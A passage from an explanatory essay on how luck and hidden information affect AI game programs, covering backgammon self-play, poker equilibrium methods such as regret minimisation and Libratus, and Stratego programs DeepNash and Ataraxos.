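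The standard deviation of the ratings was above 170 for chess and no more than 30 for poker and skat. To simulate a game that is half luck, the economists replaced every other chess result with a coin toss, and the standard deviation fell to 45. Because poker and skat were below that, they concluded that both depend mainly on luck. Edelkamp (2021), in *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*, adds that on this measure backgammon is level with skat and above poker. He objects that the economists ignored the cards each player received and that their sample of skat games was fairly small.

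The economists also found that skill matters more over many games. The university reports that after about a hundred games, a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent is "75 per cent more likely" to have won more games. The phrase is ambiguous but probably means a chance of about 75 percent. A player rated 30 points higher than an opponent wins 54 percent of single games and, by the formula above, leads after a hundred games about 80 percent of the time.

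The method measures the spread in skill among the people who play a game, but it doesn't measure how far the best of them are from perfect play. This seriously limits its use for comparing humans with machines. If everyone in a database played equally well, their ratings would bunch together and the game would look like pure luck, even if a machine could play far better than all of them.

Backgammon and the economists' own coin-toss chess would both count as games with a lot of luck, but they give the weaker player very different chances. Suppose an engine scores 98 percent against the world champion in real chess. If a coin decides every other game, the engine scores about 74 percent overall, and the champion has practically no chance of leading after a hundred games. The grandmaster in our backgammon example has a chance of about 31 percent.

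### Dice make it expensive to look ahead

Dice add noise, but they also change how hard it is to build a good program. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, ignoring order. A backgammon player has about 20 legal moves for each, so a program looking one turn ahead faces roughly 400 continuations. Strehl measured an average of 397 over 100,000 games, or 752 when the program also had to consider doubling. Tesauro gives a figure of 30 to 40 for chess.

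Looking two turns ahead, backgammon has about 160,000 continuations and chess has about 1,200. At three turns, backgammon has about 64 million and chess about 43,000. The methods that made chess programs strong in the 1970s and 1980s were therefore of little use in backgammon. Berliner chose backgammon for this reason. He wanted to study how a program should judge a position, and in chess he couldn't separate good judgment from deep search. His program, BKG, did essentially no searching.

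Looking ahead still slows programs down considerably. On one of Strehl's test machines, GNU Backgammon, a widely used free program, made about 34,000 decisions a second about which checkers to move when it didn't look ahead. Looking one turn ahead cut that to about 1,100, even though the program skips unpromising moves, but improved its PR from 2.21 to 1.25. Strehl's program, PureTD, has a larger network and scored 0.80 without looking ahead, so a program that evaluates positions well enough can be superhuman with no search.

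A program can also save time by sampling the dice. *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information Games* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) tested a search that follows one random roll at a time and repeatedly returns to the most promising lines. It did better on average than older methods across eight games with chance, with each program given ten seconds a move, but in backgammon it was only about level with the standard search used as the benchmark. Having a trained network to judge positions mattered far more. A program that instead judged positions by playing them out at random lost about 97 percent of its backgammon games against the benchmark.

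### Dice help a program that teaches itself

Dice may hinder search, but they seem to make self-play easier. Self-play can leave a program with blind spots, such as KataGo's weakness against a slow encirclement. Tesauro argued that dice prevent this by constantly pushing the game into positions that neither side would have chosen. They also help bring every game to an end, even between two players who move at random, so the network always gets a result to learn from.

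Tesauro's last point is that dice affect what the network has to learn. With dice, a small change in the position usually makes a small change in the chance of winning. In a game without chance, a position's true value can only be a win, a loss or a draw, and moving a single piece may change it from one to another. Nim is an extreme case, because one extra match can reverse the result.

Pollack and Blair tested how much of TD-Gammon's success came from backgammon itself and how much from Tesauro's learning method by replacing the method with about the simplest one possible. They took a small network with all its weights at zero, made random changes to a copy, and had the two play each other. If the copy won clearly enough, they moved the original's weights 5 percent of the way toward the copy's. After 100,000 rounds, the network won about 40 percent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately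 good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

They credited much of the success to backgammon itself, combined with self-play. But they did not think randomness was enough. Monopoly also has dice, yet an early lead in property tends to grow until the other players have no real chance. In backgammon the result stays open for most of the game, so the program can learn from nearly every move. Draws are also impossible, which prevents two copies of the program from settling into repeated draws.

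This explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports only part of it. Pollack and Blair's network never came close to the best humans, so we can't conclude from it that the game's features were enough to take TD-Gammon that far. They also didn't try their method on Monopoly. AlphaZero later taught itself chess and Go, which have no dice, so dice aren't necessary for successful self-play.

Their experiment also had trouble telling skill from luck, as human spectators do. The network improved quickly at first, then fell back to mediocre play because a worse copy would sometimes win by luck and replace it. They called this the "Buster Douglas effect," after a boxer who was briefly heavyweight champion in 1990. It could take hundreds of games to tell which of two similar players was better. They reduced the problem by having the networks play each sequence of dice twice, with the sides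 swapped. This works less well once the two games diverge, since a good roll in one may be a bad roll in the other.

Strehl deals with the noise more directly. In the later stages of training, PureTD doesn't learn from the one roll that happened to come up. For a position x it works out the best move for each of the 21 possible rolls and averages the results:

V(x) = Σ P(d) × max V(x after roll d and move a)

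The sum is over the rolls d, P(d) is the probability of roll d, and the maximum is over the legal moves a. Averaging over the rolls removes the luck of the roll from the target, but each training game takes about two to five and a half times as long.

Strehl's results support Tesauro's argument about variety. Programs that learn by self-play often need to make some deliberately random moves to see enough different positions, but Strehl found that adding such moves helped little. PureTD learned from scratch, without expert games or hand-designed features, in about 250 million games, which takes roughly 70 hours on a single workstation.

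Strehl lists three other programs, all from 2026, whose developers tried self-play first, got stuck well below the level they wanted, and switched to training on GNU Backgammon's evaluations. PureTD also seemed to have reached its limit at one point, but another 500 million games improved it a little more. Strehl concludes that a program can show no progress for a long time and still have significant room to improve.

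Backgammon programs still misjudge some positions, even after hundreds of millions of games with dice. In a back game, a player who is far behind holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a late hit. About twice in a million games, PureTD and its opponent both misjudged a complicated back game, and each kept doubling the stakes because it rated its own position as winning. PureTD won one of these games, against GNU Backgammon, at a stake of about 134 million points.

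## Why did hidden cards hold machines back, and how did they come to win at poker?

Backgammon players both see the whole board, but in Texas hold'em each player holds two cards that nobody else can see. Over four rounds of betting, the dealer turns up five cards that all players share. In each round a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand wins. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit a player may bet everything at any time. Most of the research concerns heads-up poker, which has only two players.

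Hidden cards held machines back for years, even in a fairly small game. Heads-up limit hold'em has fewer possible states than checkers. Yet a poker program first won a meaningful match against professionals 17 years after a checkers program first won a game against the world champion, according to Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*. The poker program, Polaris, narrowly won in 2008 after narrowly losing to Laak and Eslami in 2007.

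### Why a bluff has no value on its own

Suppose one bet remains and the pot is 1. The bettor holds either the best possible hand or a worthless one, and the caller's hand beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet 1 or check (bet nothing), and always bets the best hand. How often should the bettor bluff?

Let b be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins 2 against a bluff (the pot plus the bet) and loses 1 against the best hand, while folding earns 0. The caller has no reason to prefer either when

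2b − (1 − b) = 0, so b = 1/3.

The caller would do best to call every time if more than a third of the bets were bluffs, and to fold every time if fewer were. Either way, the bettor would earn less.

Now let c be how often the caller calls. A bluff wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if the caller calls, while checking a worthless hand earns 0. The bettor has no reason to prefer either when

(1 − c) − c = 0, so c = 1/2.

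A third of the bettor's bets should therefore be bluffs, but the share of worthless hands to bluff with depends on how often the bettor has the best hand. If the bettor has the best hand 50 times in 100, the bettor should bluff with 25 of the 50 worthless hands, or half. If the bettor has the best hand only 20 times in 100, the bettor should bluff with 10 of the 80 worthless hands, or one in eight. Even with the same worthless cards and the same pot, the right play depends on the other hands the player could have held.

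At these frequencies, a bluff earns nothing by itself, but bluffing makes the best hands earn more because the opponent now has to call half the time. When both kinds of hand are equally likely, a bettor who never bluffs wins 0.5 on average, because the caller can safely fold to every bet. A bettor who bluffs at the right rate wins 0.75.

This complicates the kind of search that works in chess, where a program picks the move that leads to the position with the highest value. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) points out that such values are not enough to reconstruct an equilibrium when information is hidden. In the example, bluffing and checking with a worthless hand are both worth 0 at equilibrium. Those two zeros alone don't show that a program should bluff half the time rather than always or never.

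### Learning from regret

Most strong poker programs find the right frequencies through self-play, with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced it in 2007. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Two copies of the program play each other with their current strategies, which start out random.
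2. At each decision, the program works out what each available action would have earned and subtracts what its current mix of actions earned. The difference is its regret for not taking that action. The program weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's moves were to allow that decision, supposing the player had tried to reach it. This "what if" is the counterfactual part.
3. The program adds the regrets to a running total for each action. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, or at random if no total is positive.
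4. After many rounds, it averages all the strategies it has used.

If R⁺(a) is the total regret for action a, with negative totals counted as zero, the probability of choosing a in the next round is

p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b.

In the bluffing example, suppose the two kinds of hand are equally likely, the bettor bluffs with every worthless hand, and the caller calls half the time. Calling earns ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 and folding earns 0, so the caller's current mix earns 0.25. The regret is therefore +0.25 for calling and −0.25 for folding. If this is the first round, the caller will call every time in the next one. Bluffs then lose 1 each, so the bettor builds up regret for not checking and bluffs less. Then the caller starts to regret calling. The two strategies may keep swinging, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which the bettor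 bluffs with half of the worthless hands and the caller calls half the time.

The averages approach an equilibrium because low regret leaves neither player much to gain. Suppose that after many rounds each player's average regret is at most ε, and that the first player has won v per round. Write x̄ and ȳ for the two average strategies and, as before, u(x, y) for the first player's average result. Facing all of the opponent's past strategies in turn gives the same average result as facing their average, so

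max over x of u(x, ȳ) ≤ v + ε and min over y of u(x̄, y) ≥ v − ε.

The best reply to ȳ earns the first player at most v + ε, and x̄ guarantees at least v − ε, so neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. The argument applies only to two-player zero-sum games, because it uses the same v for both players, which requires one player's winnings to equal the other's losses.

Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that a player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decisions. The program can therefore work on each decision separately, even though the decisions depend on one another. Their bound on the average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

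### A game that is nearly solved

Poker researchers measure an edge in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable edge, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand.

Researchers also measure a strategy's exploitability, which is how much more it loses per hand than an equilibrium strategy would against an opponent who knows it completely and replies perfectly. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced Cepheus, a program for heads-up limit hold'em with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. They used a faster variant of regret minimisation that never lets an action's running total of regret fall below zero, so the program can return to an action that has long looked bad as soon as it proves useful.

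Bowling and colleagues aimed for an exploitability below 1 mbb because a human lifetime is too short to detect such a small flaw. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand of limit hold'em is about 5 big blinds, so luck shifts the lifetime average by about 5/√61,000,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb. Even a perfect opponent with an edge of 1 mbb would have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. For this reason, they call the game "essentially weakly solved".

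No player can do meaningfully better than break even against Cepheus in the long run. Visitors to the project's website did much worse, losing 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb a hand over 3,564,094 hands. Bowling and colleagues also ranked the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, using half of each player's hands for the ranking and the other half to measure results, so that luck in the first half wouldn't inflate the top players' results. The best fifth still lost 87 mbb a hand. These players were volunteers, so their losses are weak evidence of how professionals would do, but the exploitability figure applies to professionals too.

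### Solving the hand in progress

No-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, because players can choose the size of their bets. Regret minimisation can't cover a game that large directly. Programs therefore solved a simplified version in advance, with similar hands grouped together and only a few bet sizes, and treated any other bet as the nearest size in that version. Rounding a $101 bet to $100 does little harm, but rounding a $150 bet to $100 can be costly.

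In 2015 one such program, Claudico, lost to four professionals by 91 mbb a hand over 80,000 hands. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a simple attacking program could exploit flaws in four programs of this type to win more than 3,000 mbb a hand, four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

The obvious improvement is to work out a more detailed strategy during play for the part of the game the players have reached, but hidden information makes this difficult. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why using a game in which only the first player sees how a coin lands. That player can sell the coin, which on average earns $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise, the second player guesses which side is up, winning $1 from the first player if right and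 losing $1 if wrong.

The second player should guess heads 25 percent of the time. The first player then earns an average of 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50 by keeping heads and loses an average of $0.50 by keeping tails, the same as by selling. If the two sale prices are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75 percent of the time. The guessing part of the game is the same in both cases, so a program that studied only that part couldn't find the right answer.

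One shortcut is to assume that the opponent has followed the program's stored strategy so far. In Brown and Sandholm's example, a player following that strategy keeps the coin three-quarters of the time when it lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. A kept coin is then heads 60 percent of the time, so the program always guesses heads. An opponent who notices can sell the coin whenever it lands heads and keep it whenever it lands tails, gaining an average of $0.75.

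A safer method starts with the value of each of the opponent's possible hands under the stored strategy. The program then solves the rest of the game in detail, under an added rule that lets the opponent take that amount for any hand instead of playing on. Because the program can always fall back on its stored strategy, a correct solution makes no hand worth more to the opponent than before. Brown and Sandholm found that estimates of these amounts worked better in practice than guaranteed limits, although the strategy is then only as safe as the estimates are accurate.

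Brown and Sandholm used this method in Libratus, their program for heads-up no-limit hold'em. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus followed a detailed stored strategy in the first two betting rounds, then usually calculated a new strategy for the rest of the hand from the third. If the opponent then bet an unfamiliar amount, Libratus calculated a reply to that exact bet. In a small version of poker, this cut exploitability from 1,465 mbb to 119. In another small version, the shortcut raised exploitability from 41 mbb to 397, while the safer method lowered it to about 10.

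The change also mattered in the full game. Libratus's stored strategy alone roughly tied with the previous best program, losing by 8 ± 15 mbb a hand, while the complete system beat that program by 63 ± 28 mbb a hand.

DeepStack, which researchers in Alberta and Prague developed independently, solves a small part of the game again at every decision instead of storing a complete strategy. In the early rounds, it uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions where its search stops. A chess network can return one number for a position, but a poker position has no single value. DeepStack's network therefore takes the pot, the shared cards and the probability of every hand each player might hold, and returns a separate value for every hand.

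### What happened against professionals

| Program | Year | Human side | Hands | Program's result (mbb a hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 2015 | 4 professionals | 80,000 | −91, on the edge of statistical significance |
| DeepStack | 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492 ± 220 |
| Libratus | 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | +147, P = 0.0002 |

DeepStack's margin is the largest, but its opponents were weaker on average. The International Federation of Poker recruited them from 17 countries and asked each to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks. Only 11 finished, one of them late. Prizes went only to the top three, so a player who fell behind had little reason to continue. Brown and Sandholm object that these professionals did not specialise in heads-up play. DeepStack beat the 11 who finished by an estimated 394 mbb a hand.

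The Libratus match is better evidence about the best humans. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the heads-up game, played Libratus for 20 days. They shared $200,000, much of it divided according to how well each had done. Libratus beat each of the four individually, and its overall margin was almost three times what professionals consider a sizable edge. Two equally strong sides would produce a result at least this lopsided about once in 5,000 such matches (P = 0.0002).

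That calculation treats the hands as independent, but they were not quite independent because both sides adapted. Each night Libratus worked out replies to up to three of the opening bet sizes that the humans had used most and that it had handled least precisely. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Noam Brown says that his team helped the humans too, by giving them a log of every hand the program had held that day. Poker players normally see an opponent's cards only when a hand goes to the end without a fold. Brown called the logs "golden information," but the professionals still lost.

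### Taking luck out of the result

The DeepStack match shows how misleading chip results can be. Three of the 11 players who finished were ahead after 3,000 hands. Martin Sturc was up by 515 mbb a hand, but a calculation that removes most of the luck put him 70 behind, with a margin of error of 119. Phil Laak, who had played Polaris in 2007, lost 774 mbb a hand in chips but only about 212 by the same calculation.

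In 2007, organisers had each deal played twice with the cards exchanged, which cancels some of the luck. Luck remains in the players' own random choices, since a program that bluffs a third of the time will sometimes do so when its opponent has a strong hand. The method also needs people in pairs, because one person playing both sides of a deal would remember the cards.

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that works with a single human player and removes more of the luck. It corrects for each card as backgammon programs correct for each roll. If a lucky card raises the value of the program's position from 2 big blinds to 5, the method subtracts 3 from the program's result. It also corrects for luck when the program chooses an action at random, because the researchers know the probabilities it used.

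Because the human can't see the program's cards, they would have acted the same way whatever the program held, as long as its bets were the same. From a single deal, the method can therefore also work out the result for every hand the program might have held. It weights each result by how likely the program was to have played that hand the same way.

As in backgammon, bad estimates don't favor either side, but they remove less luck. With DeepStack's good estimates, the method cut the standard deviation by 85 percent, so one corrected hand provides as much information as about 44 uncorrected hands (1/0.15²). DeepStack's corrected overall result was 486 ± 40 mbb a hand, more than 20 standard deviations from zero. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a cut of 68 percent for a simpler program playing itself, which makes each corrected hand equivalent to about ten uncorrected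 ones.

Researchers have since used the method in other poker tests, including those of the six-player program Pluribus and several computer poker competitions, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). Variation in human play still limits the method, because researchers can't correct for a person's choices without knowing the probabilities behind them.

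### How often would a professional be ahead of Libratus?

The luck formula from backgammon also works for poker. Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds a hand, and the P value of that result implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds a hand. The chance that the professional leads after n hands is Φ(−0.147√n / 14). DeepStack's uncorrected margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 24, so the table also gives the chances for that figure.

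| Hands played | Standard deviation 14 | Standard deviation 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 27% |
| 120,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

After 100 hands against Libratus, a professional is almost as likely to be ahead as behind. After 10,000 hands, which took each professional about a week in the match, the chance of being ahead is still between one in seven and one in four.

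Luck therefore affects results even more in poker than in backgammon, where the grandmaster had about a 31 percent chance of leading after 100 games. Libratus still had a substantial edge, about a fifth of what a player would lose by folding every hand, and the professionals had almost no chance of overcoming it over a long match.

### Isn't reading people a human advantage?

Reading opponents, which people do and these programs don't, wins money from players who give something away, but it gains very little against a program close to equilibrium. Even an opponent who knew Cepheus's whole strategy could win at most about 1 mbb a hand from it on average. Nobody has calculated such a limit for Libratus, but four specialists with daily logs of its cards didn't find a weakness large enough to beat it.

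The program doesn't need to read the human either, but its safe strategy wins less from bad players than one that exploits their mistakes. Suppose the caller in the bluffing example calls only 40 percent of the time instead of half. A bettor who keeps to the equilibrium still averages 0.75, while one who notices the mistake and bluffs with every worthless hand averages 0.80. But if the caller notices and starts calling every bet, the second bettor's average drops to 0.50.

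The difference is much bigger with real programs. Bowling and colleagues matched Cepheus against an older program, Hyperborean 2009, that a perfect opponent could beat by 441 mbb a hand. Cepheus won only 18.9. A perfect opponent could beat the 2007 version of Polaris by 276 mbb a hand, and Cepheus won 26. A player who knew these programs' weaknesses could have won many times more than Cepheus did.

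So a skilled person might well take more money from a weak player than an equilibrium program would, but that doesn't help the person in a match against the program. An equilibrium program can also win a lot from weak players without studying them, because some of their mistakes lose money against any sound strategy. The weakest fifth of the regular visitors lost 225 mbb a hand to Cepheus.

Machines can learn to exploit opponents too. Brown and Sandholm note that earlier researchers often built programs that looked for opponents' habits, such as folding too much. They mostly avoided this in Libratus because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone usually becomes exploitable. Even when Libratus repaired its strategy each night, it used the humans' bets mainly to decide which situations to study, then computed replies meant to hold up against any opponent.

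### Professionals now study with the machines

In the interview, Brown says that professional players all use bots as training tools now, and that this has become a big industry. The usual tool is a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play for a given situation. A player enters the shared cards, the pot, the bet sizes to consider and the hands each side might hold. The solver returns how often to bet, call or fold with each hand, and the player can compare those frequencies with their own.

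Brown's main example of what people learned from Libratus is the overbet, a bet larger than the pot. Brown says people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and associated much larger bets with bad players. Libratus sometimes bet everything it had into a pot of $100 or $200. Opponents with the second-best possible hand would spend minutes deciding whether it was bluffing.

The bluffing example helps explain why this works. For a pot of P and a bet of B, the same two equations give

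share of bluffs = B / (P + 2B) and share of calls = P / (P + B).

With a bet ten times the pot, about 48 percent of the bets (10/21) should be bluffs, and the opponent should call only one time in eleven. The hard part is choosing situations in which the bettor often has the best hand and the opponent rarely does. Brown says that overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

Cepheus also settled some old arguments among limit hold'em players. One was whether the dealer should ever just call as the first action instead of raising. Cepheus does this only 0.06 percent of the time. When it isn't the dealer, it plays more hands than most people do.

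Today's specialists have had years of practice with solvers that the 2017 team did not have, so Libratus's edge over them would probably be smaller than 147 mbb. They still can't memorize the whole strategy, because even limit hold'em has more than 10^13 different decisions after equivalent ones are merged, and many of them require choosing randomly between actions with exact probabilities. A person can learn the general pattern and the most common situations but has to estimate the rest at the table.

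## Does hiding much more information protect human players?

A Stratego player hides the identity of 40 pieces, some of them until the end of the game, while a hold'em player hides two cards. Stratego has no dice or shuffled cards to add chance.

The strongest piece is the Marshal, ranked 10. A piece attacks by moving onto an enemy piece, and the higher rank usually wins. The Spy, the weakest piece that can move, beats the Marshal if the Spy attacks first. Bombs can't move, but they destroy any attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or leaving the opponent with no legal move.

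### Why the poker methods didn't carry over

DeepStack and Libratus have to consider every hand a player might hold. This is feasible in hold'em because there are only about 1.6 million ways to deal two players their hands, which fits easily in a computer's memory (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026, *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*).

In Stratego, a player can put the 40 pieces on 40 squares in any order. Some pieces are identical (there are eight Scouts, six Bombs and five Miners, for example), so the number of different arrangements is

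40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33.

A computer that checked a billion arrangements a second would need about three million times the age of the universe to go through one player's possible arrangements once. The two players together have about 2 × 10^66 possible arrangements, in line with the figure of 10^66 in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022). Moves and battles rule out many arrangements as the game goes on, since a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag. But a program needs good moves from the start, when it has almost no information about the opponent's pieces.

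A game of Stratego is also long, often taking hundreds of moves. Unlike a poker hand, it doesn't break into parts that a program can solve separately, and an early move may not matter until much later.

### DeepNash and its 84 percent

DeepMind's 2022 program DeepNash chose its moves with a neural network, without search. The network took as input what the player could see, including the last 40 moves, and gave a probability for each possible move. It learned entirely from self-play.

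Ordinary self-play tends to go in circles when information is hidden. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that has drifted toward rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never settles on one third each. DeepNash's training method prevents this by penalising a player for moving away from a fixed reference strategy:

adjusted reward = reward − η log(p(a) / r(a)) + η log(p′(a′) / r′(a′))

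Here p(a) is the probability the player gives to its chosen action, r(a) is the probability of that action under the reference strategy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The last term is the same quantity for the opponent. This adjustment makes learning settle at a single point. That point isn't an equilibrium of the real game, so the method makes it the new reference strategy and starts again. In simple games, the sequence of points provably approaches an equilibrium.

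Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Starting from a reference strategy that shows heads 99.9 percent of the time, the players settled in the first round on showing heads 90 percent and 26 percent of the time. Repeating the process moves both toward 50 percent.

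DeepNash learned to bluff. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (2022) describes a game in which the network chased a human's Colonel, ranked 8, with a low-ranked Scout. The human mistook the Scout for the Marshal, tried to ambush it with the Spy, and lost the Spy.

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place in both of the site's rankings. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and a co-author of the research, said he expected DeepNash to do very well if it could enter the human World Championship.

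DeepNash did play people at the 2023 championship, in a demonstration. It won 19 games and lost 9, but Sokota and colleagues report that it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Pim Niemeijer. It was a strong player, but the best people were still better. They say its Gravon score looked so good partly because most strong players had left the site, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents there also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses a program might have. Nor did they know that its strategy was fixed, which made it safe to repeat a trick that had worked once.

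### How Ataraxos deals with the hidden pieces

Ataraxos, which Sokota and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, also learns by playing against itself. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. After each batch of games, the program becomes more likely to repeat the decisions that led to wins.

Training also includes regularisation, here a penalty that pulls the strategy back toward random play. The pull starts strong and the program changes its strategy in large steps, then the researchers reduce the pull and the step size together. With large steps and a weak pull, the program would keep switching strategies to counter its own recent play, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the pull stayed strong, the program would play too randomly to be good, and small steps from the start would make training far too slow. When the researchers weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved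 fast and then lost most of its randomness. After that it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

A third network predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on games the finished program has played against itself, where the true identities are known. It predicts one piece at a time, and each prediction depends on the earlier ones, since there is only one Marshal. The program can therefore sample likely arrangements without listing them all.

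Before each move, Ataraxos draws such a sample and tries out the candidate moves on it. The move network plays both sides for up to 40 moves, 20 each, and then estimates who is winning. In the match with Niemeijer, the program used 1,000 of these continuations and took about 1.3 seconds a move. The value of a candidate move a, written Q(a), is its average result.

It doesn't simply play the move with the highest value. As in the poker bluffing example, values alone don't show how often to choose each move, so Ataraxos takes those frequencies from the move network, which learned them in self-play. The search makes one more update of the kind used in training, with penalties for moving away from the network's probabilities, n(a), and from a nearly random reference strategy, r(a). With the penalty weights that Sokota and colleagues chose, 0.02 and 0.002, the solution is

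p(a) ∝ n(a)^0.91 × r(a)^0.09 × e^(Q(a)/0.022).

Suppose n and r both rate two moves as equally likely. If the search values one move 0.02 higher, Ataraxos plays that move about 71 percent of the time, so its choice is still hard to predict. If the difference is 0.1, it plays the higher-valued move about 99 percent of the time.

The search helped only with the first penalty, which discouraged it from leaving the network's strategy. On the researchers' own rating scale, the move network scored 2095 alone and 2218 with the full search. Without the penalty, the search scored 1733 because it exploited quirks of the network that other opponents didn't share. Replacing the trained guesses with guesses that assumed a randomly playing opponent lowered the rating by about 70 points. Most of the program's strength therefore comes from self-play, and the search adds a smaller but useful amount.

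Libratus re-solved the rest of a hand for all possible cards together, with a safeguard for each one. Ataraxos updates only its current decision, using the pieces it actually has. This lets it handle so many arrangements, but without that safeguard.

### Twenty games against Niemeijer

Besides his four world titles, Niemeijer has won 15 Dutch championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. He played Ataraxos online over three weeks, with 15 minutes a game plus three free seconds for each move. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. According to the Ataraxos game archive, which has recordings of all 20 games, he knew that the program would not adapt and that he could search for its weaknesses from one game to the next. De Boer considered this a large handicap for the program.

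Sokota and colleagues call the margin, 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws, unprecedented at the highest level of play. Max Roelofs, a three-time world championship runner-up, says margins between top players are very small because everyone has to take risks. If we ignore the draws and treat the other 16 games as fair coin tosses, a side chosen in advance would win at least 15 about once in 3,900 tries (17/65,536).

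The calculation assumes independent games, but Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that these were far from independent because Niemeijer kept changing his approach. Those changes should have helped him, so they are unlikely to explain such a lopsided score. A more serious limitation is that the match tested only one human player.

Ataraxos lost two of its 40 games at the World Championship in August 2025. These games add more styles of play, but they were demonstration games against whoever wanted to try. The record is better than DeepNash's 19–9 two years earlier, although the opponents were different. MIT's announcement of the result, Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026), says Ataraxos outperformed more expensive models. Ataraxos never played DeepNash, because DeepMind said that DeepNash's code no longer works.

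Strong players who studied the games found Ataraxos's pieces unusually hard to identify from the way they moved. The program put valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, and its arrangements were less predictable. It made some bluffs that people consider far too risky and used other common ones sparingly. When it was behind, it stalled and harassed its opponent in ways that some players thought rude. Players also said it always seemed lucky. These comments suggest that the program was better than people at hiding what it had, and that bluffing was not a human advantage.

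### People do better with fewer hidden pieces

Barrage Stratego uses the same board but only eight pieces a side. By the same count, a player can arrange them in about 1.6 × 10^12 ways, roughly 10^21 times fewer than in the full game. If more hidden information protected human players, they should do worse against AI at Barrage than at the full game.

Human players did better at Barrage. Sokota and colleagues trained a version of Ataraxos for it and arranged four 50-game series against three of the world's top four players, each a two-time world champion. The search wasn't ready when play began, so the network played the first three series without it.

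| Opponent | World ranking | Ataraxos version | Ataraxos wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | Network only | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | Network only | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Network only | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The humans won 64 of the 200 games. Niemeijer's first series was close, and two equal players would produce a result at least that good for the program about 28 percent of the time. In the second series, he already knew how the program tended to arrange its pieces, but the search more than offset that advantage. He still scored 33 percent in that series, counting draws as half, compared with 15 percent in the full game.

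Sokota and colleagues describe Barrage as a riskier game in which good play involves more bluffing. With so few pieces, one wrong guess can decide the result. The full game gives the better player hundreds of moves to recover from a bad guess and profit from the opponent's mistakes. The comparison is evidence against the idea that hiding more information helps people more, though it is imperfect because the Barrage games were faster and Ataraxos used a different program for each version.

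### Chess with most of the board hidden

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the enemy king, and the opponent may never see the attack coming. The positions consistent with what a player has seen usually number in the thousands, though they can briefly reach millions.

The players also have to consider what the other side believes. A position that White has ruled out may still matter if Black thinks it possible, or if Black thinks White considers it possible. Zhang and Sandholm show two positions, each reached after two moves by each side, that look unrelated but are linked by nine steps of this kind. Methods from poker would have to include every position linked in this way, and in Fog of War chess there can be more than 10^18 of them.

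Their program, Obscuro, stops following the chain early. It ignores a position once it can tell that the opponent knows it has ruled that position out. On each move, it does the following:

1. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen and draws a few hundred at random.
2. It builds a tree of possible continuations and uses Stockfish, the ordinary chess engine, to score the positions where the tree ends.
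3. It looks for an equilibrium of this small game with a variant of regret minimisation, extends the tree where play is likely to go, and repeats until its time runs out.
4. It chooses at random among at most three moves, with the probabilities it has computed.

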